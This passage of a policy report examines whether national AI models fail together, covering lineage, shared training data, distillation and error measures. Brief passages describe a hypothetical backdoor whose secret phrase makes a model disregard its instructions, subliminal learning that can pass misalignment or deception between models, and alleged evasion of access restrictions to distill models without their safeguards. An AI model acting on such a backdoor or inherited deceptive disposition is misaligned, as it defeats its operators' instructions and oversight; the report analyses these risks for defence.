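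The models' countries of origin do not seem to explain which pairs did well. The least correlated pair, with a score of 0.80, was OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, both American. Voting among three of their versions achieved 59% of the possible gain, and voting among five achieved 69%. One of the most correlated pairs, with a score of 2.40, combined an American model, Claude 3.0 Haiku, with a Chinese one, DeepSeek-Coder-V2. Voting among five versions made results worse for only one pair, the French model Ministral 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, which is Chinese.

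Nogueira and colleagues attribute these differences to model strength. Weak models tend to make the same simple errors, while strong models avoid them and fail in more distinctive ways. If so, several national models that all lag well behind the best ones could make many of the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the opposite, with more accurate models making more correlated errors, so the relation may depend on the task. Even the best mixed pair, GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-OSS, solved 97% of problems by voting, compared with 98% for GPT-OSS alone. A government that replaced the strongest available model with a vote among weaker ones could make more errors.

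Failures that look different can also have one cause. For a problem about connected values on a grid, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the programs relied on overall quantities such as the size of the grid and ignored how the values were arranged. Counts of coincident failures on one set of tests may therefore understate the flaws that models share, since the same flaw could make them fail together on other inputs.

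The models in this study were well behind the best of 2026, and the study used contest problems, which are small and precisely specified. Nogueira and colleagues argue that such problems are a best case for independence, because real software adds ambiguity and tangled dependencies. That seems likely for joint failures caused by misunderstanding, though nobody has shown it for large systems. Both 2026 studies also test programs that models wrote, not the judgements a model would make when advising a ministry.

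### A faulty update that missed most of China

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 is a rare case in which countries' different software choices led to visibly different outcomes. On 19 July, the American security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Nadeau (2024), in *Recent CrowdStrike outage*, reports that it affected nearly 8.5 million computers, almost 1% of all Microsoft systems, and caused major disruption at airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency call centres. CrowdStrike blamed a bug that had let its systems push bad data to customers' computers, according to Fortune's *CrowdStrike blames ‘undetected error’ for outage that grounded thousands of flights* (2024).

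China largely escaped the 2024 CrowdStrike outage. South China Morning Post's *Microsoft outage leaves China largely untouched as tech self-sufficiency campaign pays off* (2024) reported that the country's airlines and banks kept working, while foreign businesses and luxury hotels there had trouble. NBC Chicago's *Here's why China was largely unaffected by Friday's IT outage* (2024) reported that a Gartner analyst told CNBC the outage had almost no effect on public life there. The Straits Times' *Tech Outage Leaves China Unscathed Showcasing Drive for Self-Sufficiency* quoted Li Xiaodong of the Internet Society of China, who attributed this to the very small number of CrowdStrike users in the country.

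Shao (2024), in *Global tech outage raises security alert*, an article in the state-run China Daily, cited experts who said the episode showed the need for technological independence. The outage does support the narrower claim that a country which does not use a component cannot suffer from a defect in it. But the foreign firms that had trouble were also in China, so the protection came from the software on the machine, not the country it was in. More than 99% of Microsoft systems worldwide also kept running, and a hospital in Ohio with a different security product would have had the same protection as a bank in Shanghai.

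China was mostly unaffected by the CrowdStrike outage because few Chinese organisations would buy from an American firm that had been outspoken about cyber threats from Beijing, according to the BBC, as quoted in Slashdot's *One Nation Mostly Unaffected by the Crowdstrike Outage*. China had not planned this protection as a safeguard against accidents either.

The outage also differs from the joint failures in the programming experiments because one company sent the same defective file to all its customers. It therefore provides no evidence on whether a Chinese and an American security product, developed separately, would fail on the same difficult input. For national AI, the outage is better evidence for controlling updates separately than for training models separately. Two countries that run identical copies of an open-weight model, each deciding when to install changes, could avoid a bad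 update from abroad but would still share every flaw in the original weights.

National software can also create a monoculture within a country. The BBC names Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei as the dominant cloud providers in China. A faulty update from one of them could cause outages in China like those CrowdStrike's update caused elsewhere, while leaving most of the world unaffected.

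## How national models are built and what they share

Many national models start from foreign weights, although the case for diversity assumes that they come from separate pipelines. Chae, Kim and colleagues searched academic papers, policy reports and industry documents for *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety* (2025) and found no agreed definition of a sovereign model. They define one as a model that has a domestic developer, uses locally sourced or curated training data, and is presented as a national alternative to the dominant English-centred models. Thailand's Typhoon-Llama3, Sweden's Nordic-Llama3 and France's Mistral models all meet this definition, but the Thai and Swedish teams started from weights that Meta had already trained.

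### Four routes to a national model

Post-training a foreign open-weight model produces the least independent kind of national model. Post-training changes the assistant's manner, its fluency and some of its refusals, but its architecture, vocabulary and nearly all its knowledge come from abroad. AI Singapore, which runs Singapore's national model programme, describes one such model in *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-8B-VL* (2025). The team trained Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct on about nine million pairs of instructions and responses. Alibaba's model was already a finished assistant, so the Singaporean model began with Alibaba's post-training as well as its pre-training.

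Continued pre-training changes a foreign model more deeply, because the model learns from far more new text. In *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT* (2025), AI Singapore reports using about 100 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of Southeast Asian text. Alibaba had trained the underlying Qwen3-32B on 36 trillion, according to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025), so the new text adds less than 0.3%. To make humain-m3, the Saudi company Humain trained the Chinese model MiniMax-M3 on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic, at least ten times as much as AI Singapore used. Teams can't add new text indefinitely, because long training on it alone tends to erase older skills. They can also extend the model's vocabulary, as the Japanese company Rakuten did for an early Japanese model. According to NVIDIA, it expanded the vocabulary of the French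 model Mistral-7B from 32,000 entries to 48,000.

A team that trains a published architecture from random initial weights reuses the design and often much of the training recipe and code, but the final parameter values come from its own training run. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, such a team makes a new draw, while a team that adapts a foreign model starts from someone else's draw.

The most independent way to build a national model is to create a new design and use the team's own data and tools. No model in the table below does this fully, since even the most original teams keep most of the standard Transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models. Some have replaced important parts of it.

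One national programme can build its models in several ways and from several base models. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION v4* includes versions built on Google's Gemma and on Apertus, the Swiss national model. TechNode reported that the programme had dropped Meta's model in favour of Qwen. A SEA-LION model built on Qwen may therefore have more in common with another country's adaptation of Qwen than with a SEA-LION model built on Gemma.

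### Fifteen national models compared

The table orders the models roughly from the most borrowed to the most separate. Several use a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many sub-networks and a router sends each token through only a few of them. "Active" parameters are the ones that process a given token. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token.

| Model | Country | Starting weights | Architecture | What the team added |
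|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION v4.5 27B | Singapore | Qwen3.6 (China) | Mixed linear and full attention | Post-training on outputs of a larger Qwen model |
| Rakuten AI 3.0 | Japan | DeepSeek V3 (China) | Mixture of experts, 37 billion active | Further training for Japanese |
| SEA-LION v4 32B | Singapore | Qwen3-32B (China) | Dense | About 100 billion tokens of regional text |
| humain-m3 | Saudi Arabia | MiniMax-M3 (China) | Same as MiniMax-M3 | Over a trillion tokens of Arabic |
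| Latam-GPT | Chile and partners | Llama 3.1 70B (US) | Dense | Latin American text |
| HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think | South Korea | Random, but with Qwen's vision encoder | Language model plus vision encoder | The language model |
| A.X K1 | South Korea | Random | Mixture of experts, 519 billion (33 billion active) | All weights |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | South Korea | Random | About 750 billion parameters | All weights |
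| Mistral Large 3 | France | Random | Mixture of experts, 675 billion (41 billion active) | All weights |
| GigaChat 3 Ultra | Russia | Random | Mixture of experts, 702 billion (36 billion active) | All weights |
| Sarvam 105B | India | Random | Mixture of experts | All weights, with much Indian-language data |
| Solar Open 2 | South Korea | Random | Mixture of experts, 250 billion (15 billion active) | All weights, a modified linear attention |
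| Apertus 70B | Switzerland | Random | Dense | All weights, an openly documented corpus |
| Falcon-H1 34B | United Arab Emirates | Random | Attention combined with state-space layers | All weights, a hybrid design |
| Motif 3 Beta | South Korea | Random | Mixture of experts, 314 billion (13 billion active) | All weights, its own attention variant and kernels |

Four of the five adapted models at the top start from Chinese weights, and HyperCLOVA X contains a Chinese component. These fifteen models aren't a random sample, but they show that a programme meant to reduce dependence on American AI can create dependence on a Chinese laboratory. For correlated failure, a parent model's nationality matters less than whether two countries chose the same parent. Rakuten AI 3.0 and SEA-LION, for example, descend from different Chinese models.

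"Random" in the table is usually based on the developer's own claim, although South Korea's government has also checked some of the Korean claims. The entry for SEA-LION v4.5 is based on *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, a summary by the hosting company Featherless AI. Models with separate weights can still depend on the same hardware supplier. Apertus, Mistral Large 3 and the Korean finalists all relied on Nvidia chips.

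### South Korea defines an independent model

South Korea has had to decide publicly how much a national model may borrow from other models. Its science ministry runs a contest to develop "independent" foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others can build on. In August 2025 it chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research, and planned to drop one every six months, according to The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*. The government supported them with about 200 billion won ($136 million), The Korea Times (2025) reported. The original target was 95% of the performance of the world's leading models.

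The project notice defined an independent model as a domestic one whose developers carry out everything "from model design to pre-training", in contrast to a fine-tuned foreign model. Digital Today describes three sets of criteria behind this definition:

- Technical: a team may use open-source designs, but it must reset the weights and train them itself.
- Policy: the team must be able to develop and operate the model at any time without foreign control, including control through a licence.
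- Ethical: the team must follow licences and disclose what it drew on.

The disputes began on 1 January 2026, two days after the teams presented their models. Seok-hyun Ko, who runs an AI startup, claimed that Upstage's Solar Open 100B was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Upstage held a public briefing the next day and showed its training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Many people in the Korean AI community, including a researcher at Upstage's rival Kakao, rejected Ko's claim.

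The complaint against Naver Cloud had more substance. Naver's model used a vision encoder, a separate network that converts images into numbers a language model can process. *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* (Lee, 2026) reports that an analysis released to developers found 99.51% similarity between that encoder's weights and those of Alibaba's encoder. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*, Naver replied that the encoder was a compatible tool it could later replace with its own.

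On 15 January the ministry eliminated two teams, Naver Cloud and NC AI, though it had planned to drop only one. NC AI had scored poorly. Naver's scores were high enough, but it failed the independence test. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said Naver had disclosed in its technical report that its video and audio encoders used an open model's weights unchanged. According to the briefing transcript in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), the ministry accepted that using external encoders is common but objected that Naver's were "in a frozen state", with no further training. Naver's argument that the encoders were only a small part of the model arrived too late for the ministry to consider.

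The size of a borrowed part is a poor guide to its importance. Because Naver left the encoder frozen, its model and Alibaba's would convert the same picture into the same internal numbers. If an attacker altered a picture so that the encoder misrepresented it, both language models would receive the same false description, though they might respond to it differently. Training the encoder further would have weakened this link. The ministry distinguished between frozen and retrained weights to promote national self-reliance, but the distinction is also sensible for assessing correlated failure.

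The ministry also examined the other teams' technical reports and concluded that those teams had designed and trained their own models. It treated complaints about how Upstage and SK Telecom credited their references as an ethical shortcoming that did not decide the result. *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (The Asia Business Daily, 2026) reports that Ryu promised clearer rules, including scores that depend on how much of the training a team did itself. Naver later built its own encoder, which it presented in *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026).

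A startup called Motif Technologies took the vacant place. Its Motif 3 model scored 47 on an international index of model performance, ahead of Upstage (37), SK Telecom (35) and LG (31) (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). Expert judges credited Motif with developing its own technology from the architecture down to the kernels (이, 2026, *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배*). The ministry nonetheless eliminated it in August 2026. The total scores were 70.6 for SK Telecom, 69.9 for Upstage, 69.0 for LG and 65.8 for Motif, which did worse with the expert and user panels (Kim, 2026, *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*). A contest that rewards overall usefulness may not keep the model that differs most from the rest.

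The ministry plans to choose two finalists in February 2027, after a third evaluation. It also plans a separate programme to build a more advanced model, partly because foreign models' rapid progress has made the original goals harder to reach (The Korea Times, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, 2026). The finalists will be the first invited to join it (이, *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중*, 2026). The government has budgeted 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), most of it for 10,000 Nvidia chips (Nam, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, 2026). SK Telecom, Kakao and KT planned to open public AI services based on Korean models on 15 December 2026 (ABC Color, *Corea del Sur anuncia que pondrá en marcha el 15 de diciembre*, 2026). If those services succeed, much of the country will depend on a few domestic models.

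### How to tell whether two models share an ancestor

The simplest evidence of a model's origin is the configuration file that developers publish with an open-weight model, which lists its architecture and layer sizes. Rakuten (2026) announced Rakuten AI 3.0 as part of a government-backed programme to speed up Japanese AI development. According to Coinlive, Rakuten did not identify the base model, but users found "deepseek_v3" in the configuration file, along with a matching size and context length. A configuration file can't show whether a team copied the weights or only the design. TylorShine's *RAI-3.0-R1-VECTOR* subtracts DeepSeek V3's weights from Rakuten's to isolate what Rakuten's training changed, which is useful only if Rakuten started from those weights.

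Comparing weights directly is more informative. Investigators often use cosine similarity, which treats two sets of weights as arrows and measures how closely they point in the same direction. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Two independently trained matrices with a million entries each, centred on zero, would typically have a similarity within a few thousandths of 0, so a similarity of 99.51% across a whole encoder would be practically impossible by chance.

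Ko's case against Upstage shows how cosine similarity can mislead. He reported a similarity of 96.8% in some of the model's LayerNorm parameters, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. These parameters rescale the values passed between layers, and they typically start at 1 and stay positive. If two unrelated sets of values have the same mean m and standard deviation s, their cosine similarity is about m²/(m² + s²). With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.18, that is 0.97. Pearson correlation subtracts the mean first, so it would be close to zero for the same two sets. In the Naver case, both measures were high.

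Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, made a similar argument at the briefing, Digital Today reported. He said that the disputed parameters were about 0.0004% of the model and that independent models naturally have similar ones. He added that only about 80,000 of the 196,000 entries in Solar Open's vocabulary, or 41%, also appeared in the other model's, while related models usually share more than 70%. The training logs were better evidence than either figure, because they record how the weights developed.

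Low similarity between two models' weights doesn't prove that the models are independent. A developer can reorder a network's internal units, and rearrange the connections to match, without changing any output, yet an entry-by-entry comparison will then find almost no resemblance to the original. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed, Kuditipudi and Liang, 2025) presents formal tests of the null hypothesis that two models started from independent random weights. If investigators can make assumptions about how developers trained the models, they simulate equivalent copies of each one and check whether the real pair is more alike than the copies are. This gives an exact probability of seeing so much similarity by chance. The tests correctly identified every related pair among 21 open-weight models. A second method compares the models' internal activity. It can detect borrowed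 layers even after a developer has changed the architecture or tried to hide the copying, but it doesn't give an exact probability.

In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of deriving its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The models' layers differ in size, so HonestAGI could not compare their weights entry by entry. It instead calculated the standard deviation of the attention weights in each layer and compared how this varied from each model's first layer to its last. The two patterns had a correlation of 0.927, which the group took as a sign that Huawei had continued training Alibaba's model. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied this, saying that it had developed and trained Pangu on Huawei's own Ascend chips and that some of the code came from open-source projects, used under their licences.

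Such a profile contains only a few dozen numbers for each type of weight. Networks with similar designs and training recipes could develop similar profiles without any shared ancestry, so the 0.927 correlation means little without a measure of how often unrelated models score as high. Neither the correlation nor Huawei's denial settled whether the models shared ancestry. Huawei could have published training logs and early checkpoints, as Upstage did. These records would be hard to fake convincingly, and governments that buy a national model for its independence could require them in the contract.

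### How many models descend from Qwen

Hugging Face, the website where developers publish most open-weight models, reported in spring 2026 that Alibaba's Qwen family had over 113,000 derivatives, more than Google's and Meta's models combined. The count exceeded 200,000 when it included every model that its publisher had tagged with Qwen's name.

These totals are a better measure of Qwen's popularity than of national dependence. Many derivatives are compressed copies or small adapters, which add a small set of weights to an unchanged base model. *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* (Raschka, 2026) describes one such adapter, which specialises a Qwen model for programming. Most derivatives have no connection with any government. Qwen is also a family of many models, and two derivatives share weights only if their base models do. The count still matters for national programmes because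 a popular base attracts more attackers, who can study its weights at leisure. A ministry that adapts the same base is exposed to those attackers even if no other government uses it.

### Why a shared architecture matters less than shared weights

Teams that train their own weights increasingly choose similar designs. Most models in the table that started from random weights use a mixture of experts, because it has the capacity of a very large model but costs far less to run. Upstage's earlier Solar Open 100B activated only 12 billion of its roughly 100 billion parameters at a time, according to Digital Today's *Upstage unveils in-house LLM Solar Open 100B as open source*.

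Attention mechanisms are converging for the same reason. Attention lets a model draw on earlier parts of a text when it predicts the next token. To do this, the model stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token it has read, so the store grows with the length of the text. Grouped-query attention shrinks the store by having several attention heads, the units that search the text in parallel, share the same keys and values. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced, keeps a compressed version of them. Linear attention replaces the growing store with a summary of fixed size. Upstage's Solar Open 2 alternates three layers of Kimi Delta Attention, a linear variant from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with one layer of grouped-query attention, as Raschka describes. Upstage altered this variant, according to *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). Even Motif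 3, the most original of the Korean models, takes its compressed attention partly from DeepSeek's designs.

Mistral Large 3, GigaChat 3 Ultra and Rakuten AI 3.0 all use a mixture of experts with multi-head latent attention, much as DeepSeek V3 does, but only Rakuten's model contains DeepSeek's weights. If someone had planted a backdoor in DeepSeek V3, so that a secret phrase made the model disregard its instructions, the backdoor would be in those weights. Rakuten's model would probably inherit it unless later training happened to remove it, while the French Mistral and Russian GigaChat models could not get it from the published design. The same is true of DeepSeek V3's factual errors and blind spots, which came from its own training run.

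Models from different countries can still share some weaknesses if their architectures are similar. Linear attention compresses a long document into a fixed-size summary, so models that rely on it may lose similar details. Models with similar designs can run on the same optimised kernels, so one faulty kernel could affect all of them. The French, Russian and Japanese models could also make the same mistakes if their developers trained them on much the same text.

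## Shared web text and training on other models' outputs

A team that trains its own weights still needs trillions of words of text, and many teams get most of theirs from Common Crawl. This non-profit organisation has been copying large parts of the public web for more than a decade and lets anyone download the copies.

### How a web crawl becomes a training corpus

Developers usually start from a cleaned version of the crawl. The best known is FineWeb, an English corpus from Hugging Face, which also publishes FineWeb-2 for other languages. Hugging Face's software extracts the text from saved pages, sorts it by language, and removes duplicates and low-quality pages. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a model that its developers call sovereign, reports that FineWeb-2 draws on 96 Common Crawl snapshots and holds about five billion documents. The team used its German, French, Italian, Portuguese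 and Spanish parts.

The technical report *Apertus* (2025) documents the Swiss model's corpus in unusual detail. The team started from FineWeb, FineWeb-2 and related collections and filtered them further:

- It removed text from websites that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025, even if Common Crawl had copied the text years earlier. This cost about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the rest.
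- It replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with neutral markers.
- It trained classifiers to recognise toxic text in nine languages and dropped the worst 5% of documents in each.
- For twenty languages with plenty of web text, not counting English, it kept the third of documents with the highest quality scores, and only the top tenth late in training.

The team prepared about 8.6 trillion tokens for the first of five training stages. About 97% came from Common Crawl, and most of the rest was computer code. The last stage had more code and added Wikipedia and translated texts, but about 90% of it still came from Common Crawl. The English collections (FineWeb-Edu, FineWeb-HQ and DCLM-Edu) are overlapping selections from the same crawl, and the same classifier picked the educational pages in two of them. Two national teams that chose different collections could therefore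 still train on many of the same pages.

Very little of Apertus's training text is specifically Swiss. The team found only four sources on Swiss culture and law that met its standards, and it left them out of pre-training to keep the process neutral. Apertus learned from a great deal of German, French and Italian text, but most of that probably came from Switzerland's larger neighbours. In the first part of post-training, about 1.3% of the 4.2 million examples were in Romansh or Swiss German or were about the project's charter.

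Countries whose languages are rare online have even less text to train on. Korean makes up 1.3% of FineWeb-2's documents and Hindi 0.5%. A Korean or Indian team that wants trillions of tokens will probably fill most of the gap with English, which already made up more than half of Apertus's first training stage. Humain's trillion tokens of Arabic show that a determined team can train on more text in its own language.

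If thousands of web pages repeat a false claim, models that learned from those pages may all repeat it, and if almost no pages describe a particular kind of emergency, the models may all handle it badly. Bommasani and colleagues' experiments, in which small classifiers shared training records, are consistent with this. The size of the effect is hard to isolate in large language models because teams that share text usually share methods too. Most developers also publish too little for outsiders to measure how much two corpora overlap. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) partly addresses this for Apertus with a searchable index of its first-phase training text, which investigators could use to check whether a false claim in the model's answers came from that text.

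### Training on another model's answers

In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong model, discards the bad answers and trains its own model to produce the good ones. Reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that some models write before they answer, are especially useful because they also show how to reach an answer. The strong model can also score answers from the developer's model for reinforcement learning.

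Even Apertus, a Swiss project that values openness and legal compliance, trained on other models' outputs. Its developers needed examples of better and worse answers, so they had five models by Meta and Alibaba write some. For contested moral and political questions, they wrote a Swiss AI Charter of eleven articles, one of which requires the AI to leave control with humans and not to seek power. In a survey of 163 Swiss residents, an average of 97% of those who took a side on an article agreed with it. But Alibaba's Qwen3-32B scored the answers used to train Apertus to follow the Charter, on a scale from 1 to 9. A systematic mistake in those scores could have passed into Apertus. AI Singapore built one of its SEA-LION models on the weights of Qwen3-32B, so Alibaba's model helped shape two national models that look unrelated.

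Model-written text also reaches new models by accident, because AI writes a growing share of the web text that Common Crawl copies. Hopkins and colleagues point out that nothing in such text reliably shows which model produced it. A national team may therefore be unable to tell whose model wrote some of its training data.

Several models may withstand this recycling better than one. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) began with identical copies of a small language model. They trained one, two, four or sixteen copies on separate portions of a fixed amount of Wikipedia text, then pooled the text the copies wrote and divided it among them for the next round, for ten rounds. A single model trained on everything was better at predicting real Wikipedia text in the short run, but groups of models did better over more rounds, and the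 best number of models rose with the number of rounds. This supports training national models on different text, but the models were thousands of times smaller than current ones, and the experiment measured average quality, not how often the models failed together.

### What American developers allege about Chinese laboratories

Distilling a rival's closed model without permission is controversial. In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, Just Security reported. Lawfare reported that Google had described an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) makes the most detailed accusation, that three Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September the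 National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six companies of unauthorised distillation. The volumes they gave, as reported by MeriTalk, are much less exact than Anthropic's.

| Accuser | Accused | Alleged volume |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges with Claude |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude |
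| Anthropic, February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges with Claude |
| NSA, FBI and CISA, September 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.AI | Billions of tokens in millions of interactions since late 2024 |

The alleged amounts differ greatly in importance. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would be about three times the 4.2 million examples in the first part of Apertus's post-training, while DeepSeek's would be less than 4% of that 4.2 million. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, to grade answers for reinforcement learning, and to produce "censorship-safe" versions of politically sensitive questions. Anthropic also says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

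These remain allegations. Anthropic says it identified the laboratories from IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, in some cases with help from industry partners, but it did not publish the records. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are committing ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reports that the September advisory calls distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that, according to the advisory, the Chinese government was probably aware of it. China's foreign ministry rejected "unfounded accusations", and its embassy in Washington called the talk of distillation a deliberate attack on the country's AI industry. Hindustan Times' *Is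 China Stealing American AI?* reports that some US researchers, including the OpenAI executive Dean Ball, do not think distillation is the main reason for recent Chinese advances.

There is better public evidence for the practice in general. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and The Straits Times published the results in November as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The documents describe researchers who used American models to produce answers, code and solutions for training Chinese models, and companies that wrote software to automate the work. They do not prove the specific claims about fraudulent accounts. Distillation is not illegal in itself, though it can breach a company's terms of service.

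The US government has so far mostly issued warnings. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes an April memo to federal agencies from Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy director. In July, US officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu, who defended it as a standard technique and made no concrete commitments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and the Entity List, a US trade blacklist. According to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026), the US had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the list over distillation by mid-October. In November, the US announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips.

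The legality of the distillation does not affect correlated failure. If the allegations are true, six leading Chinese developers trained on outputs from the same few American model families, and national models built on Chinese weights, such as Humain's, Rakuten's and some of AI Singapore's, may have inherited what those developers' models learned. Their resemblance to American models would probably be uneven. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reported that Anthropic says illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that Kratsios said the copies do not match the originals' full capabilities. Such models could share the American models' factual mistakes but lack their refusals.

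### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distilled data can also carry traits that nobody can see in it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In their main experiment, they instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a student, a second copy of the same model, on the numbers. The student developed a preference for owls. They found the same effect when the data was code or reasoning traces, and when the trait was misalignment.

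Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, using Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and 10,000 number sequences for each animal. Before training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers to questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, the figure rose as high as 50.4% when the researchers trained and tested the student with Qwen's default system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation). It rose as high as 97.9% with a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT.

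The trait passes mainly between models with the same starting weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain why:

1. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations, the numbers it calculates internally while processing text, in a fairly constant direction. Adding that direction by hand, as a "steering vector", has much the same effect as the instruction.
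2. The shift also slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes, in ways specific to that model.
3. A student with the same weights can match those numbers by learning the same shift, and a love of cats comes with it. In a different model, other directions represent cats, so the numbers do not lead the student to them.

Tests with Qwen and OLMo, an American open model, fit this account. The direction that represented a trait in one model helped predict numbers that the same model had written under the trait's influence. OLMo's direction made predictions of Qwen's numbers worse, but directions did help across two OLMo models that had the same base and different post-training.

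The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found it with LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small adapter, but not when they adjusted all the weights. They also did not find it in Meta's Llama 3.1. The wolf figure fell from 50.4% to 12.9% when they left out the default system prompt that the student had seen in training. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's models, but these results may not apply there because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

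Later experiments suggest that passing on a hidden trait can have wider effects. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's preference can also shift a student towards clusters of related preferences. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used students trained on number sequences to interpret prompts for an image generator, which then drew the teacher's preferred animal more often. They also identified the trait of nearly every student from its weights alone. If this method also works on less obvious traits than a favourite animal, a government could use it to inspect a model before adopting it.

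For national models, the danger is greatest when they share a base. If two countries adapt the same version of Qwen and one trains its model on data the other's model generated, a disposition to deceive could pass between them, and no filter on the text would catch it. Fully retraining the weights would make this less likely. SEA-LION v4.5, which learned from a larger Qwen model, is probably at less risk than its origins suggest, because models of different sizes have different weights.

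When models have different base models, distillation mainly passes on what the text expresses, such as opinions, factual mistakes, refusals and habits of reasoning, which developers can at least look for. The use of Qwen's ratings for Apertus and the alleged campaigns to distill Claude both involve different base models, so a hidden trait of Claude's would be unlikely to reach a Chinese model through unrelated answers.

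### State media in other countries' models

Governments can also influence foreign models without contacting their developers, because state media are part of the web. *Propaganda Is Already Influencing Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports large amounts of material from China's propaganda authorities in open Chinese-language training sets. Commercial models had memorised distinctive phrases from this material. The strongest evidence is that an open-weight model gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions after the researchers trained it further on state media. Commercial models also answered questions about Chinese politics more favourably in Chinese than in English.

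Influence of this kind could reach many national models, because developers who want multilingual data draw on the same collections. Russian and Mandarin are the two largest languages in FineWeb-2, with about 589 billion and 544 billion words, according to *FineWeb2* (2025). Most of this text is probably not state media, but Apertus's filters would not necessarily remove any propaganda it contains. A toxicity classifier detects abuse, which official news reports seldom contain, and a classifier that rewards structured, informative text might even favour them. Developers would have to look for state media specifically and decide which countries' media count.

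An error from this source would depend more on the language of a question than on where developers trained the model. If several governments used their own models to interpret Chinese-language reports during a crisis, the models could all be biased in the same direction, even those with entirely separate weights.

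## How often different models make the same mistakes

Models from different developers often learn from the same web pages and sometimes from each other's answers, which could lead them to make the same mistakes. Researchers test this by asking many models the same questions and comparing their wrong answers. The overlap can look mild or alarming depending on the measure.

### How to measure shared errors

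Agreement when both are wrong is the easiest measure to understand. It is the share of questions both models got wrong on which they chose the same wrong answer. If each question has four options, two models that picked at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. The measure does not show how often both models are wrong on the same question. Two models that were both wrong on only five of a thousand questions would score 100% if they chose the same option on all five.

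The pairwise error correlation (ρ) ignores which wrong answer each model gave. If two models are wrong on shares e₁ and e₂ of the questions, and both are wrong on a share b, then

ρ = (b − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

The numerator of ρ is how far joint errors exceed chance, and the denominator scales it so that two models with identical errors score 1. Models with unequal error rates cannot reach 1, which makes ρ misleading for a national model that lags behind the leaders. If the leading model gets 5% of questions wrong and the national model gets 30% wrong, including all of the leading model's errors, the national model never corrects the leading one, yet ρ is only 0.35. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) shows that ρ and similar measures can rank two comparisons in the wrong order when the systems fail at different rates.

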